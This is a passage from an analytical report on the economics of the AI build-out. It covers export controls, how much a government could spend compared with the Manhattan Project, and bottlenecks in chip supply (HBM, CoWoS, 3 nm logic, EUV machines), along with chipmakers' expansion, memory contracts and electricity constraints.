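Controls on chip sales to China probably have little effect on total AI investment at present, because the main chipmakers have more orders than they can fill. TSMC can make chips for American buyers with the capacity it would have used for China. The controls would reduce investment much more in a slump, when a company that lost one market could not easily find other customers.

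Export controls have a larger but mixed effect inside China. Ramesh reports that analysts partly blame the controls for Chinese hyperscalers' low spending, and also mentions those companies' emphasis on efficiency. The controls also give the Chinese government a stronger reason to fund domestic chipmakers. They may therefore reduce private spending on data centres while increasing public spending on fabs.

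### How much a state could spend

Past national projects give a rough upper limit for a government that treats a technology as decisive. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each cost about 0.4% of US GDP in their most expensive year, according to the Congressional Research Service. US GDP is now about $32 trillion, so an equivalent programme would cost

0.004 × $32 trillion = $128 billion a year.

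Berg and Ho use a higher figure for Apollo, 0.8% of GDP (equivalent to $256 billion today), because they count all of NASA. The 0.8% figure may be too high, since the Congressional Research Service's figures show Apollo taking two-thirds of NASA's budget at its peak, which implies about 0.6% for the whole agency.

Two broader comparisons suggest that governments could spend even more. Federal spending on all research has fallen from 2% of GDP in the 1960s to 0.6%, according to ITIF's *Government funding the unsung hero of innovation and progress* (2025). Returning to the old peak and giving the whole increase to AI would provide about $450 billion a year. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* puts the Senate's planned defence budget at 3.22% of GDP and contrasts this with the 5% that Trump has asked of NATO allies.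 Closing that gap would provide about $570 billion a year.

| Benchmark | Share of US GDP | Amount today | Compared with five-firm capex in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy research at its peak | 0.1% | $32 billion | 4% |
| Manhattan Project or Apollo at its peak | 0.4% | $128 billion | 16% |
| All of NASA at the Apollo peak | 0.8% | $256 billion | 32% |
| Federal research back to its 1960s share | 1.4% extra | about $450 billion | 56% |
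| Defence raised to 5% of GDP | 1.8% extra | about $570 billion | 72% |
| Five-firm capex | 2.5% | $795 billion | 100% |

AI Arsenal, the Pentagon's proposed computing programme, would therefore be closer in scale to the energy research of the 1970s than to the Manhattan Project. An equivalent of the Manhattan Project would cost as much as the five firms spend in two months. About three-quarters of their capex is for AI, and such a programme would cost a fifth of their annual AI capex. At the growth rate of 2024–26, private capex rises by $128 billion in about three months.

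Public spending of $128 billion also wouldn't add that much computing power. If chip production is already at its limit, a government mostly outbids companies for the same chips or raises their price. To increase the total, it would have to pay for new chip factories and power plants, which take years to build.

Berg and Ho did find that a national project could make a single training run much larger. They calculated that $244 billion a year for three years could support a run of about 1.2×10^29 FLOP, more than 5,000 times the compute used for GPT-4. They assumed that 80% of the money would go on hardware, that chip performance per dollar would improve by 30% a year, and that the run would last 100 days. The five firms now spend three times that annual budget, but they divide their chips among many developers and customers.

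A government could bring those chips together. Berg and Ho estimate that combining America's AI compute in one organisation would increase the compute available to the largest project four to five times. Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025 suggest a similar gain, since the five leading developers together had about 3.5 times as much computing power as OpenAI alone. Combining the chips would depend more on legal authority or the companies' cooperation than on money, and existing customers would lose access to them.

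### Whether states have recognised AI's value

The budgets may be small because governments do not yet believe that AI will be decisive, or because they do believe it but see no need to pay while private firms are already spending so much.

In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would start to see AI as a decisive military technology around 2026 or 2027, and would then consider whether it needed an AGI Manhattan Project. The rhetoric is roughly on schedule, but spending is behind. Federal AI research cost about 0.013% of GDP in 2025, a thirtieth of the Manhattan Project's share at its peak.

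In June 2026 Trump ordered the government, and the national security agencies in particular, to adopt AI quickly. Later that month the White House asked Congress for $87.6 billion in emergency funds, none of it specifically for the AI software those orders required. *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (Lackey, 2026) adds that the military buys most such software from the accounts that also pay for training and maintenance, and that the Iran war had drained those accounts. Lackey's company sells this software to the Pentagon and would gain from a larger budget, but the lack of specific funding in the White House request is a matter of record.

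There is also good evidence that states don't need to pay. NITRD describes federal AI research as deliberately complementing industry's investment. The armed forces can buy access to commercial models for a small fraction of what they cost to develop, and the Pentagon is already adding them to its battle-management systems. A government that wanted America to lead in AI could reasonably let companies spend $795 billion while it concentrated on permits, power and security.

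But if governments were leaving AI to the private sector for this reason, we would expect them to keep funding what companies neglect, such as basic research. The White House has instead proposed cutting research outside defence by 10% in 2027, according to Buntz. CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb* argues that private capital can't replace public support for basic science, and that these cuts come as China expands its own state-funded research. At a hearing, lawmakers also questioned the White House's science policy director, Michael Kratsios, about nearly $1 billion in delayed National Science Foundation grants, Scientific American reports.

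Private spending therefore explains why no country has an AI budget on the scale of the Manhattan Project, but not why the US government has left its own AI orders without dedicated money or tried to cut the research that companies are least likely to fund. Washington seems to have only partly recognised AI's value. The Pentagon has asked for enough money to suggest it takes AI seriously, while Congress still puts munitions and missile defence first.

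This matters most if private investment falls. To replace all of the five firms' capex, the US government would have to spend the equivalent of about three-quarters of its defence budget, or six times the Manhattan Project's share of GDP. It could keep a few large projects going through a slump, but replacing the whole private build-out would take something close to wartime mobilisation.

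## Which steps of chip production limit the supply of AI chips?

AI companies want more chips than manufacturers can make. In May 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, called chip production "a binding constraint" on the growth of computing power. According to CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), electricity for data centres was the most common obstacle in 2024 and 2025, and the chip shortage will probably last at least another year.

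CNAS relies heavily on statements by executives, who may blame a shortage rather than admit they ordered too late. It also uses the shortage to argue against selling AI chips to China. But rental prices support its account. In spring 2026 an Nvidia H100 cost more to rent than it had several years earlier, although old chips normally get cheaper as better ones arrive. Rents don't show which step is the problem, because a lack of power or buildings would raise them too. Better evidence of a chip shortage is that TSMC reportedly turned down requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more manufacturing capacity.

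Individual companies can still run short of something else first, as Microsoft did in October when its suppliers delivered data-centre capacity late.

### The four main inputs

| Input | What it does | Who makes it | AI's share of supply | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge logic wafers | Become the processors that do the calculations | TSMC (about 90%) | 10–12% in 2025 | Newest AI process running at full capacity |
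| HBM | Feeds data to the processor | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | about 90% in 2025 | Sold out |
| Advanced packaging (CoWoS) | Joins processor and memory | TSMC | around 90% in 2025 | Tight but easing |
| EUV machines | Print the finest patterns on logic and memory wafers | ASML | roughly a quarter in 2026 | Planned output below demand for 2027 and 2028 |

The first three shares are Epoch AI's estimates for Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, the four largest designers of AI chips. The share for EUV machines is a rough calculation from the figures below. The descriptions of logic, memory and packaging date from May 2026, and the description of EUV machines dates from October.

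### How Epoch AI measured AI's share

No company publishes how many wafers go into AI chips, so Epoch AI estimated supply and demand separately and divided one by the other. For demand, it worked out from company revenue how many chips of each type the four designers had sold. It added chips still in Nvidia's and AMD's inventories, then converted the totals into components. For logic, the conversion is

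wafers = chips ÷ (chips per wafer × logic yield × packaging yield),

where each yield is the fraction that survives that stage. In an invented example, a wafer holds 30 chips, 70% of them work, and 95% of those survive packaging. A million finished chips then need about 50,000 wafers.

Epoch AI estimated the supply of each component differently. For wafers, it divided TSMC's reported revenue from each generation of manufacturing process by the price of a wafer, about $20,000 for the 3 nm process (smaller numbers mean newer processes). It then scaled the result up to include other manufacturers. For HBM, it measured supply in dollars, starting from the memory maker Micron's estimate of a $35 billion market in 2025. For CoWoS, it used analysts' estimates of TSMC's monthly capacity. It also allowed for the weeks between making a component and selling the finished chip.

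Epoch AI found that the four designers used over 90% of CoWoS capacity and HBM supply in 2025, but only about 12% of leading-edge logic. Its later quarterly estimates are slightly lower, at 87% for CoWoS, 90% for HBM and 10% for logic. Most of the difference for logic is probably because the earlier study assumed a longer delay between making a wafer and selling the chip, so it compared 2025's chips with an earlier, smaller supply of wafers.

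The estimates depend on many assumptions about products, prices and yields, but independent figures are similar. TrendForce put Nvidia's share of HBM in 2025 at 68%, and Epoch AI put it at 69%. Errors of a few percentage points would not change the contrast between logic and the other two components.

AI's share of a component's supply shows whether AI companies can get more of it by taking it from other buyers. In 2025 nearly nine-tenths of leading-edge logic went into phones, computers, networking equipment and other products, so AI chip designers could get more by outbidding those customers. Hardly anyone else was using CoWoS packaging, so TSMC had to build more capacity. A share near 100% does not prove that there is a shortage, however. Manufacturers make HBM and CoWoS packages almost entirely for AI chips, so AI's share would be high even if there were a surplus.

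HBM is an intermediate case. Finished HBM has few other buyers, but it is made of DRAM, which phones and computers also use. Memory makers can therefore produce more HBM by making less standard DRAM, though a gigabyte of HBM takes three to four times as many wafers as a gigabyte of standard DRAM.

### From packaging to memory

Packaging limited supply the most in late 2024 and early 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used 98% of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. TSMC roughly doubled that capacity, from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025, and the share the designers used fell to 84%.

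Analysts expect packaging capacity to reach 90,000–110,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, an increase of about 43%. TrendForce expects AI server shipments to grow 32% in the same year, so the packaging shortage should keep easing. The comparison is rough because newer chips have larger packages, so fewer fit on each wafer. CNAS reports that analysts cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip production from four million to three million because of a lack of CoWoS capacity.

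High-bandwidth memory (HBM) became scarce as the packaging shortage eased. The four designers bought 64–68% of the world's supply during 2024 and 97% in the last quarter of 2025. One reason is that newer chips hold more memory: 80 gigabytes in Nvidia's H100, 141 in the H200 and 288 in the B300. Nvidia's spending on HBM nearly tripled in 2025, while the whole market roughly doubled.

The other reason is that Chinese buyers lost access to HBM when US export controls took effect in December 2024. They had stocked up just before. Samsung alone shipped an estimated seven million stacks to China that month, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Buyers other than the four designers took about 36% of HBM by value in the last quarter of 2024 and 15% in the next quarter. Some of the rise in the American companies' share therefore came from the loss of competing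 buyers, and that part is weak evidence of how fast their own demand was growing.

Memory also accounts for most of what the components of an AI chip cost.

| Component spending by the four designers | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | $12.1 billion | $31.5 billion |
| CoWoS | $4.0 billion | $8.3 billion |
| Logic | $3.1 billion | $7.0 billion |
| Other parts | $2.8 billion | $5.3 billion |
| Total | $22.0 billion | $52.1 billion |

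HBM's share of the total rose from 55% in 2024 to 60% in 2025. Its quarterly share rose more, from about half in the first quarter of 2024 to about two-thirds in the last quarter of 2025.

When HBM limits production, making more of one AI chip means making fewer of another, even if the two use different processors. IFP, another Washington think tank, calculated that making 100,000 H200s for China could delay about 75,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s, because an H200 has 141 gigabytes of HBM and a B200 has 192. IFP assumed that HBM supply can't increase at all, which is roughly true over a few months but not over several years.

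AI companies can't easily avoid the shortage by using ordinary memory. In *Dylan Patel* (2026), the founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in March that a stack of the latest HBM transfers about 2.5 terabytes a second, while ordinary DRAM transfers 64 to 128 gigabytes a second through the same length of a processor's edge. A processor receiving data 20 to 40 times more slowly would spend most of its time waiting. Developers could sell a slower, cheaper service, but Dylan Patel thinks customers with valuable work would rather pay for speed.

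### Why logic tightened so quickly

AI used only a tenth of the world's leading-edge logic in 2025, up from 7% the year before. If its share kept growing at the same rate, about 40% a year, AI would take another six or seven years to use all of it, so it is not obvious how logic could become a bottleneck.

But these shares combine two generations of manufacturing. Most AI chips sold in 2025 used the older 5 nm family, while the newest ones, including Nvidia's Rubin and Google's seventh-generation TPU, use 3 nm. Epoch AI estimates that the world produced about 2.4 million wafers in the 5 nm family in 2025 and 1.4 million at 3 nm. Apple probably took more of the 3 nm wafers than the four AI chip designers combined.

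Patel estimates that enough Rubin chips to fill a one-gigawatt data centre take about 55,000 wafers at 3 nm. He expected American data centres to add about 20 gigawatts in 2026. If they used only Rubin chips, they would need

20 × 55,000 = 1.1 million wafers,

or more than three-quarters of the world's 3 nm output in 2025. Many of the chips installed in 2026 are older, and TSMC's 3 nm output is growing, so the actual share is lower. But the calculation shows how a change of process could take AI from a minor customer to the main one within a year or two.

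TSMC's 3 nm fabs ran at about 70% of capacity in early 2025, according to CNAS. Since late 2025 they have run near or above 100%, partly because TSMC has put off maintenance. Customers have booked its next process, 2 nm, through 2028. In April 2026 TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said supply would not catch up with demand until 2027.

Outbidding phone makers is also harder than the shares suggest, because TSMC does not always sell to the highest bidder. CNAS reports that TSMC holds capacity for long-standing customers such as Apple, even at lower prices, in case AI demand disappears. Patel says TSMC also prefers orders for ordinary server processors to orders for AI chips, because it considers the server business more stable. He says that when Google asked in late 2025 for more 2026 capacity, TSMC could offer only 5–10% extra. Patel says he inferred this account from supply-chain data,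 but CNAS also reports that Google failed to secure enough capacity for its 2026 targets.

Logic is now a bottleneck as well as memory. In May, CNAS considered supplies of both especially tight, and the head of SK Hynix has said that the memory shortage could last until 2030. Making more processors would achieve little without high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to go with them.

### How AI raises the price of phones and computers

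An iPhone has 12 gigabytes of memory, according to Patel. A B300 has 288 gigabytes of HBM, which takes three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte as iPhone memory. The wafer capacity used for one B300's memory could therefore have supplied the memory for 72 to 96 iPhones.

AI chip designers can pay more for those wafers than phone makers can, because they earn far more from each one. Patel estimated in March that the cost of the memory in an iPhone had risen from about $50 to about $150, and that more expensive storage chips would add roughly another $50. Apple can absorb some of that increase on a $1,000 phone, but a company selling cheap phones can't, because memory makes up more of its costs and its profit margins are thinner. Patel's analysts reported that the Chinese companies Xiaomi and Oppo were halving production of their cheaper models.

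The market research firm IDC published new forecasts in December. *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026) gives the main figures for phones, and *等等党死心了！内存危机引爆PC大涨价* (凤凰网, 2026) gives those for computers.

| IDC forecast, December 2026 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Phones shipped | 1.09 billion (−14%) | 953 million (−12.6%) |
| Average phone price | $586 (+28.7%) | $682 (+16.5%) |
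| PCs shipped | 255 million (−13.9%) | 227 million (−11.2%) |
| Average PC price | about +20% in first nine months | +15.7% |

Phone shipments would fall below a billion for the first time since 2012, and PC shipments would be the lowest since 2005. Multiplying price by quantity gives worldwide phone spending of about $640 billion in 2026, 11% more than in 2025, for 14% fewer phones.

The rise in average phone prices overstates how much the prices of individual models have risen. If manufacturers stop making $150 models, the average rises even if every remaining model costs the same, though anyone who wanted a $150 phone would have to spend more or go without. IDC also expects phone makers to raise the prices of existing products by 10–30%.

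IDC's figures show a much smaller fall in phone sales than Patel suggested in March, when he said sales might drop to 800 million in 2026 and 500–600 million in 2027. If IDC is right, phone buyers have freed up far less memory for AI than he expected.

Falling phone sales also free up only a limited amount of memory. About 180 million fewer phones will ship in 2026 than in 2025. Even if each of those phones had used as much memory as an iPhone, the wafers saved would supply HBM for only about two million B300s. The true number is smaller because most of the lost sales are of cheap models with less memory. Nvidia sells millions of AI chips a year, so the extra HBM would help for a few months at most.

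AI now takes about half of the world's DRAM and storage-chip capacity through long-term agreements and firm orders, according to IDC figures reported in *Your Next Phone Could Cost 30% More* (Faisal, 2026). CNAS put AI's share of DRAM demand above half in May, whereas Patel thought in March that consumer devices still accounted for more than half of memory demand. On any of these estimates, AI companies could roughly double their memory supply by taking everything that remains, but after that it could grow only as fast as total production.

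IDC does not expect the shortage to ease until late 2028, according to Hunt's *Think PC prices are bad now?* (2026). Even if AI demand fell, PC sales might not recover quickly. TechSpot's *PC shipments are headed for their lowest level since 2005* (2026) mentions only a slight rebound in 2028.

### How many AI chips the world's EUV machines could make

Memory makers and TSMC can build more fabs, but the new fabs will need EUV machines. Patel expects these machines to become the main limit by 2028 or 2029. In the interview, he calculated how many gigawatts of AI chips the machines could make each year.

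He began with one gigawatt of Rubin chips. Each of the 55,000 wafers at 3 nm goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, which makes 1.1 million passes. The same gigawatt needs about 6,000 wafers at 5 nm and 170,000 memory wafers, which together bring the total to about two million passes. One machine handles 75 wafers an hour and works 90% of the time, so in a year it can do

75 × 0.9 × 8,760 hours ≈ 590,000 passes.

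Two million passes therefore need 3.4 machines, which Patel rounds up to 3.5. He estimates that chipmakers already have 250–300 EUV machines. He expected ASML to make about 70 in 2026 and 80 in 2027, rising to about 100 in 2030, which would bring the total to around 700. If all of them made AI chips, they could produce

700 ÷ 3.5 = 200 gigawatts a year.

The same figures suggest that AI already uses roughly a quarter of EUV capacity. Twenty gigawatts would occupy 70 of the machines in use at the start of 2026.

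In July, ASML (2026) said it had capacity to make about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026 and planned to add 30% for 2027. That comes to about 150 machines over the two years, which matches Patel's assumption. ASML was also considering adding another 30% for 2028, which would raise output to about 110 machines a year, more than Patel expected even in 2030.

The table starts from 275 machines at the beginning of 2026 and assumes that chipmakers retire none of them.

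| ASML's output after 2027 | Machines by the end of 2030 | Most AI chips they could make in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at the 2027 level | 680 | 194 gigawatts |
| Rises 30% in 2028, then stays level | 755 | 215 gigawatts |
| Rises 30% every year to 2030 | 865 | 247 gigawatts |

Patel's figure of 200 gigawatts therefore holds up fairly well. Even very fast expansion by ASML raises the total by only about a quarter, because chipmakers already own, or will receive by 2027, so many of the machines they will be using in 2030.

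Other assumptions matter more. Patel deliberately ignored improvements in the machines' speed, although he says their capabilities have more than doubled since ASML first sold them. If the average machine handled 100 wafers an hour instead of 75, the limit would rise from 200 gigawatts to 267. ASML also sells upgrades for machines already in use. 3D DRAM, a new type of memory, could need far fewer EUV passes, but chipmakers don't expect it before the end of the decade.

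Some of his assumptions make the limit too high. A machine delivered late in 2030 can't work for the whole year, and ASML takes many months to reassemble and test each one at the customer's fab. Leaving out the 100 machines due in 2030 cuts the limit to about 170 gigawatts. Phones, computers and ordinary servers will also need some of the capacity. If AI gets half of it, all 700 machines would make 100 gigawatts of AI chips a year.

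Patel puts the cost of a gigawatt of AI capacity at roughly $50 billion, so 100 gigawatts would cost $5 trillion. Aschenbrenner's forecast of $8 trillion in 2030 would need 160 gigawatts, or 80% of all EUV capacity on Patel's figures. Using every EUV machine for AI would supply 200 gigawatts a year and cost $10 trillion, which is also Davidson's ceiling. EUV capacity is therefore large enough for AI investment to grow several times over, but probably not large enough for everyone's plans. Sam Altman of OpenAI wants to add a gigawatt a week by 2030, or 52 gigawatts a year. Patel thinks that Anthropic and Google will each want about as much, and Elon Musk has talked about 100 gigawatts a year. Together these plans would need 256 gigawatts a year, 56 more than all EUV machines could supply.

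In the three cases in the table, the number of EUV machines would grow from about 340 at the end of 2026 to 680, 755 or 865 at the end of 2030, or about 19%, 22% or 26% a year. The equivalent instantaneous rates are 17%, 20% and 23%. These are close to the 22% that Davidson forecast for chip production, although none of his four comparisons used data on EUV machines. Faster machines would raise production further. But AI investment could keep growing at its recent 60% a year only if AI chips took a rapidly increasing share of EUV capacity or buyers paid more for each chip.

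Dwarkesh Patel suggested avoiding the limit by returning to 7 nm fabs, which can make chips without EUV. Dylan Patel thought this possible if computing power became valuable enough, but expected the chips to perform much worse than one would expect from their raw speed. Large models run on many chips at once, and data moves far more slowly between chips than within them. Dividing the same work among more, weaker chips therefore wastes much of their capacity. These chips would add to the supply, but they would cost more and use more electricity.

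In March, Patel said that chipmakers lacked finished fabs to put new EUV machines in, and that few new memory fabs would be ready before late 2027 or 2028. The machines themselves were not yet the main problem. Since then, demand for them has risen faster than ASML planned for. In October its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that planned supply for 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet demand, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026). Some customers already want to order for 2029 and 2030.

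Orders placed during a shortage can overstate what customers need. After the pandemic, chip buyers ordered more than they wanted to make sure they got enough, and manufacturers who believed those orders built too much. But an EUV machine costs $300–400 million, so chipmakers have a strong reason not to order more than they need. If most current orders reflect real need, EUV machines could start to limit chip production as soon as the new fabs open.

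## Why does supply respond slowly to more money?

TSMC spends far less on new factories than cloud companies spend on AI. Its capex budget for 2026 is $60–64 billion, while nine American and Chinese cloud companies will spend about $957 billion, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports that TSMC made both decisions in October. Even after allowing for power shortages and customers' finances, TSMC still saw more demand than supply and expected supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*.

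TSMC's budget is not directly comparable with that of the nine cloud companies, which also pay for memory, buildings and power equipment. TSMC is expanding quickly by its own standards. The midpoint of its 2026 budget is 52% above its 2025 spending, but the cloud companies are raising theirs by 106%. TSMC's capex has stayed close to a third of its sales, judging by figures in its *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) and its October forecast.

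| TSMC | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $90 billion | $122 billion | about $176 billion |
| Capex | $29.8 billion | $40.9 billion | $60–64 billion |
| Capex as a share of revenue | 33% | 34% | 34–36% |

TSMC may have left its budget unchanged because it was unable to spend more in 2026, rather than because it was reluctant to expand. It said in October that chipmaking equipment was in short supply. Analysts on average expect its capex to rise to about $75 billion in 2027, and Goldman Sachs and UBS expect $85–90 billion, according to 张 in *台积电法说会*.

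### Why a sold-out chipmaker expands carefully

A chipmaker has to commit money to a fab two or three years before it opens and then needs customers for the decades it can run, whereas a cloud company that loses confidence in AI can order fewer servers next quarter. In January Wei, TSMC's chief executive, admitted to being "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real, and said a careless expansion would be "a big disaster" for TSMC. Wei had spent three or four months asking cloud companies how AI helped their businesses, and had checked that they could afford their plans.

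TSMC makes its own estimate of demand rather than simply adding up its customers' forecasts. In July Wei said that each customer was honest but that "all the truth together is not a truth" (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). For example, if five companies each expect to win 30% of a market, they will order enough chips for 150% of it. TSMC also checks the progress of data centres so that its chips don't end up in storage.

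Memory makers have overbuilt more recently. In past booms they expanded together, and two or three years later a glut followed and prices collapsed. This happened after the boom of 2018 and again in 2023, according to *삼성·SK·마이크론의 '메모리 5년 계약' 시대의 다른 셈 법* (박, 2026).

An invented example shows why this keeps happening. Three equal companies each sell 100 memory chips at $100, and each chip costs $17 to make. Each company earns $8,300, a gross margin of 83%, which is what SK Hynix reported for the second quarter of 2026. Suppose the price falls by the same percentage as total supply rises.

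| Who expands by 20% | Price | Profit of a company that expands |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $100 | $8,300 (no expansion) |
| One company | $93.30 | about $9,160 |
| All three | $80 | $7,560 |

Each company gains by expanding alone, but all three lose if they expand together, even before they pay for the new fabs. During a shortage they therefore do best if they all hold back. Shortages turn into gluts because each company still has a reason to expand.

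TSMC also benefits from the shortage, though less through higher prices. Its gross margin rose from 59.9% in 2025 to 66.4% in the third quarter of 2026. Its finance chief, Wendell Huang, credited full factories and better productivity, and said price rises in recent years had only covered higher costs. Wei joked about being jealous of a memory company's 86% margin, but said TSMC's customers could not survive if it suddenly charged four or five times as much.

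A chipmaker that turns away too many orders also risks losing customers to a rival. Analysts have repeatedly asked TSMC about Samsung and Intel, and in October Wei said TSMC had no intention of leaving business to others. TSMC has nearly 20 fabs under construction, so fear of a later slump explains its behaviour better than a deliberate effort to keep chips scarce.

### How long a new fab takes to help

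TSMC normally stops adding capacity for a manufacturing process once it has reached its target, according to TrendForce. It has made an exception for 3 nm, the process used for the newest AI chips, because of AI demand. In October it announced a 3 nm fab in Tainan, in addition to the three it had already planned.

| New 3 nm fab | Planned start of production |
|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 |
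| Arizona, second fab | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, extra fab announced in October 2026 | First half of 2028 |
| Japan, second fab | 2028 |

The extra fab should start production 15 to 20 months after the announcement. That is faster than the two to three years Wei gives for a typical fab, perhaps because TSMC already has a cluster of fabs in Tainan. But it can't ease the shortage TSMC expects in 2027. By the time it opens, the nine cloud companies will probably have raised their annual spending by another 60%.

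The same delay applies to the whole budget. Wei said in January that TSMC's 2026 spending would add almost nothing to that year's output and only a little to 2027's, with most of the benefit coming in 2028 and 2029. Until then, TSMC is trying to get more wafers out of its existing fabs, partly by converting 5 nm equipment to make 3 nm chips.

More capex doesn't buy proportionally more chips. From 2014 to 2023, TSMC's capex grew about 15% a year and its wafer capacity about 8%, according to a 2024 study by Epoch AI. If that relationship holds, capex growth of 50% a year would raise capacity by 27% a year. TSMC's current expansion is about that fast, and 27% is close to the 25% a year implied by Davidson's rate of 22%. Capacity could grow more slowly, because it costs substantially more per wafer for 2 nm chips than for 3 nm chips, and TSMC expects the next process to cost even more.

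Some of TSMC's largest announcements are not firm commitments. In July it promised another $100 billion for Arizona, which brought the total to $265 billion. Analysts asked twice for a timetable, and Wei said it would depend on the market. He expected strong demand until 2029 or 2030 but was not sure whether it would dip before then. By October customers were raising their orders so often that Wei could not tell whether the gap between supply and demand would widen or narrow (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*).

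### How buyers take on some of the risk

Buyers can persuade a chipmaker to expand faster by promising to pay even if they later need fewer chips. Memory makers have gone furthest in asking for such promises. The Samsung and Micron figures below date from early August. The SK Hynix figures date from late October and were reported by 권 (2026) in *SK하이닉스 "14곳과 장기공급계약…5년 넘는 계약도 요청*.

| | Contracts | Amount covered | What buyers put up |
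|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | Signed with five large data-centre customers, nearly agreed with five AI companies | Aims for 60–70% of memory capacity | Prepayments, about a quarter already received |
| SK Hynix | Signed with 14 customers | More than half of capacity in 2027 and 2028 | Deposits |
| Micron | 16 signed | At least about $100 billion across 14 of them | $22 billion in prepayments and financial commitments, including $18 billion in cash deposits |

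Micron's contracts are the strictest. Customers must pay a certain amount even if they do not take the chips, and the contracts set minimum and maximum prices. SK Hynix argues that a glut is unlikely because it is expanding only to meet confirmed demand, according to 박 and 권 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "10여개 고객과 5년 LTA"⋯AI 메모리 공급부족 장기화 전망[컨콜종합]*. In August its board approved two new fabs costing about 54 trillion won, or $35 billion (권, 2026, *SK하이닉스, 용인 Y2·청주 M17에 54조원 투자*).

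The contracts protect a new fab for only part of its life. Most of Micron's contracts run from 2026 to 2030, so a fab that opens in 2028 or 2029 would have only two or three years of guaranteed sales. Samsung partly avoids this by extending its contracts by a year every year. Prices are also a weakness, because the companies renegotiate them once or twice a year. And a customer in financial trouble might not be able to buy what it promised.

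Several much larger deals are still only intentions. The partnership worth more than $500 billion that Nvidia and SK Hynix's parent group announced in July rests on letters of intent (Chen, 2026, *SK Hynix and Nvidia strike long-term deal to co-develop next-generation HBM*), although Nvidia and SK Hynix had signed a multi-year agreement in June to develop and supply memory (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia and SK hynix ink multi-year memory co-development and supply agreement*). Also in July, a South Korean presidential adviser said that SK Hynix and Samsung "will pursue" $950 billion of memory sales to American companies (AsiaOne, 2026, *South Korea's SK Hynix, Samsung Elec sign $1.2t partnership*). These totals probably overlap, so adding them would overstate the demand that memory makers can rely on.

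Customers have also reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and EUV machines, according to Epoch AI. That would shift much more risk to them than a deposit does, because they would lose the money if demand collapsed. Hsiao (2026), in *South Korean chipmakers face financing dilemma behind AI memory demand*, describes talk of the reverse, with memory makers financially supporting AI customers to protect future orders. A supplier that did this would take on more risk, because it could lose both the loan and the sale if a customer failed. TSMC said in July that it had no such arrangements.

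Tesla and SpaceX have started their own chipmaking project, Terafab. Wei said in October that TSMC was discussing whether it could use the project's capacity. The two sides have not settled who would own what, but Wei insisted that TSMC would have to run any plant it took part in. If Terafab's backers paid for the building, they would take on the financial risk and TSMC would supply the expertise. Without an experienced partner, money would not get them chips quickly. Wei estimates that it takes about five years to adopt a leading-edge process, design a product for it and reach high-volume production.

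### Data centres and electricity

TSMC's customers also need data centres and electricity to run the chips. When Wei asked cloud companies about electricity, they replied that they had started planning for it five or six years earlier and that TSMC's chips were the bottleneck. Customers who want more wafers have a reason to play down their other problems. TSMC has since sent its own staff to check on American data centres and power supplies, and says the results are good. But at least some companies do face delays, since late deliveries made Microsoft cut its capex forecast.

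Time limits the supply of electricity more than money does. In a 2024 study, Epoch AI estimated that a gas plant without carbon capture costs about $900 per kilowatt. An H100 needs 1.7 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, so the plant costs about $1,500 per chip, or 5% of the chip's price of roughly $30,000. Epoch AI's estimates from 2024 and 2025 show how long the waits are likely to be.

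| What a data centre may have to wait for | Typical time in the United States |
|---|---|
| The data centre itself | 1–2 years |
| A gas or solar plant | Under 2 years |
| Electrical transformers | Up to 2 years |
| A grid connection for a new power plant | About 5 years in the queue |
| A transmission line | About 10 years |

A company could therefore finish a data centre and a gas plant within two years and still wait years for the grid to connect them. Avoiding that wait is the main attraction of generating power on site, but other obstacles remain. Amazon signed a contract for up to 960 megawatts from a nuclear plant next to its data centre in Pennsylvania, but two utilities tried to limit it to 300 megawatts, arguing that the deal let Amazon avoid its share of the grid's costs. New gas plants may also need new pipelines. There is some reason for optimism, because the United States added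 a net 250 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity between 2000 and 2010, an average of 25 gigawatts a year.

Local opposition can stop a project that has both money and electricity. On 3 November 2026 American voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites a CNBC count of 41 measures to restrict construction, across ten states. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

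These votes apply only to particular places, so a developer can usually look for another site. It would then have to start again with land, permits and a grid connection, which could add years to the project. So for now, local opposition is more likely to delay the build-out than to cap it, but that would change if whole states adopted similar restrictions.

### How a 2024 forecast has fared

In 2024, Epoch AI studied whether training runs could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. It concluded that they probably could, and that electricity would be the first limit, followed by chip production. Two years later, some of its estimates have proved much more accurate than others.

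| Estimate in 2024 | Evidence since |
|---|---|
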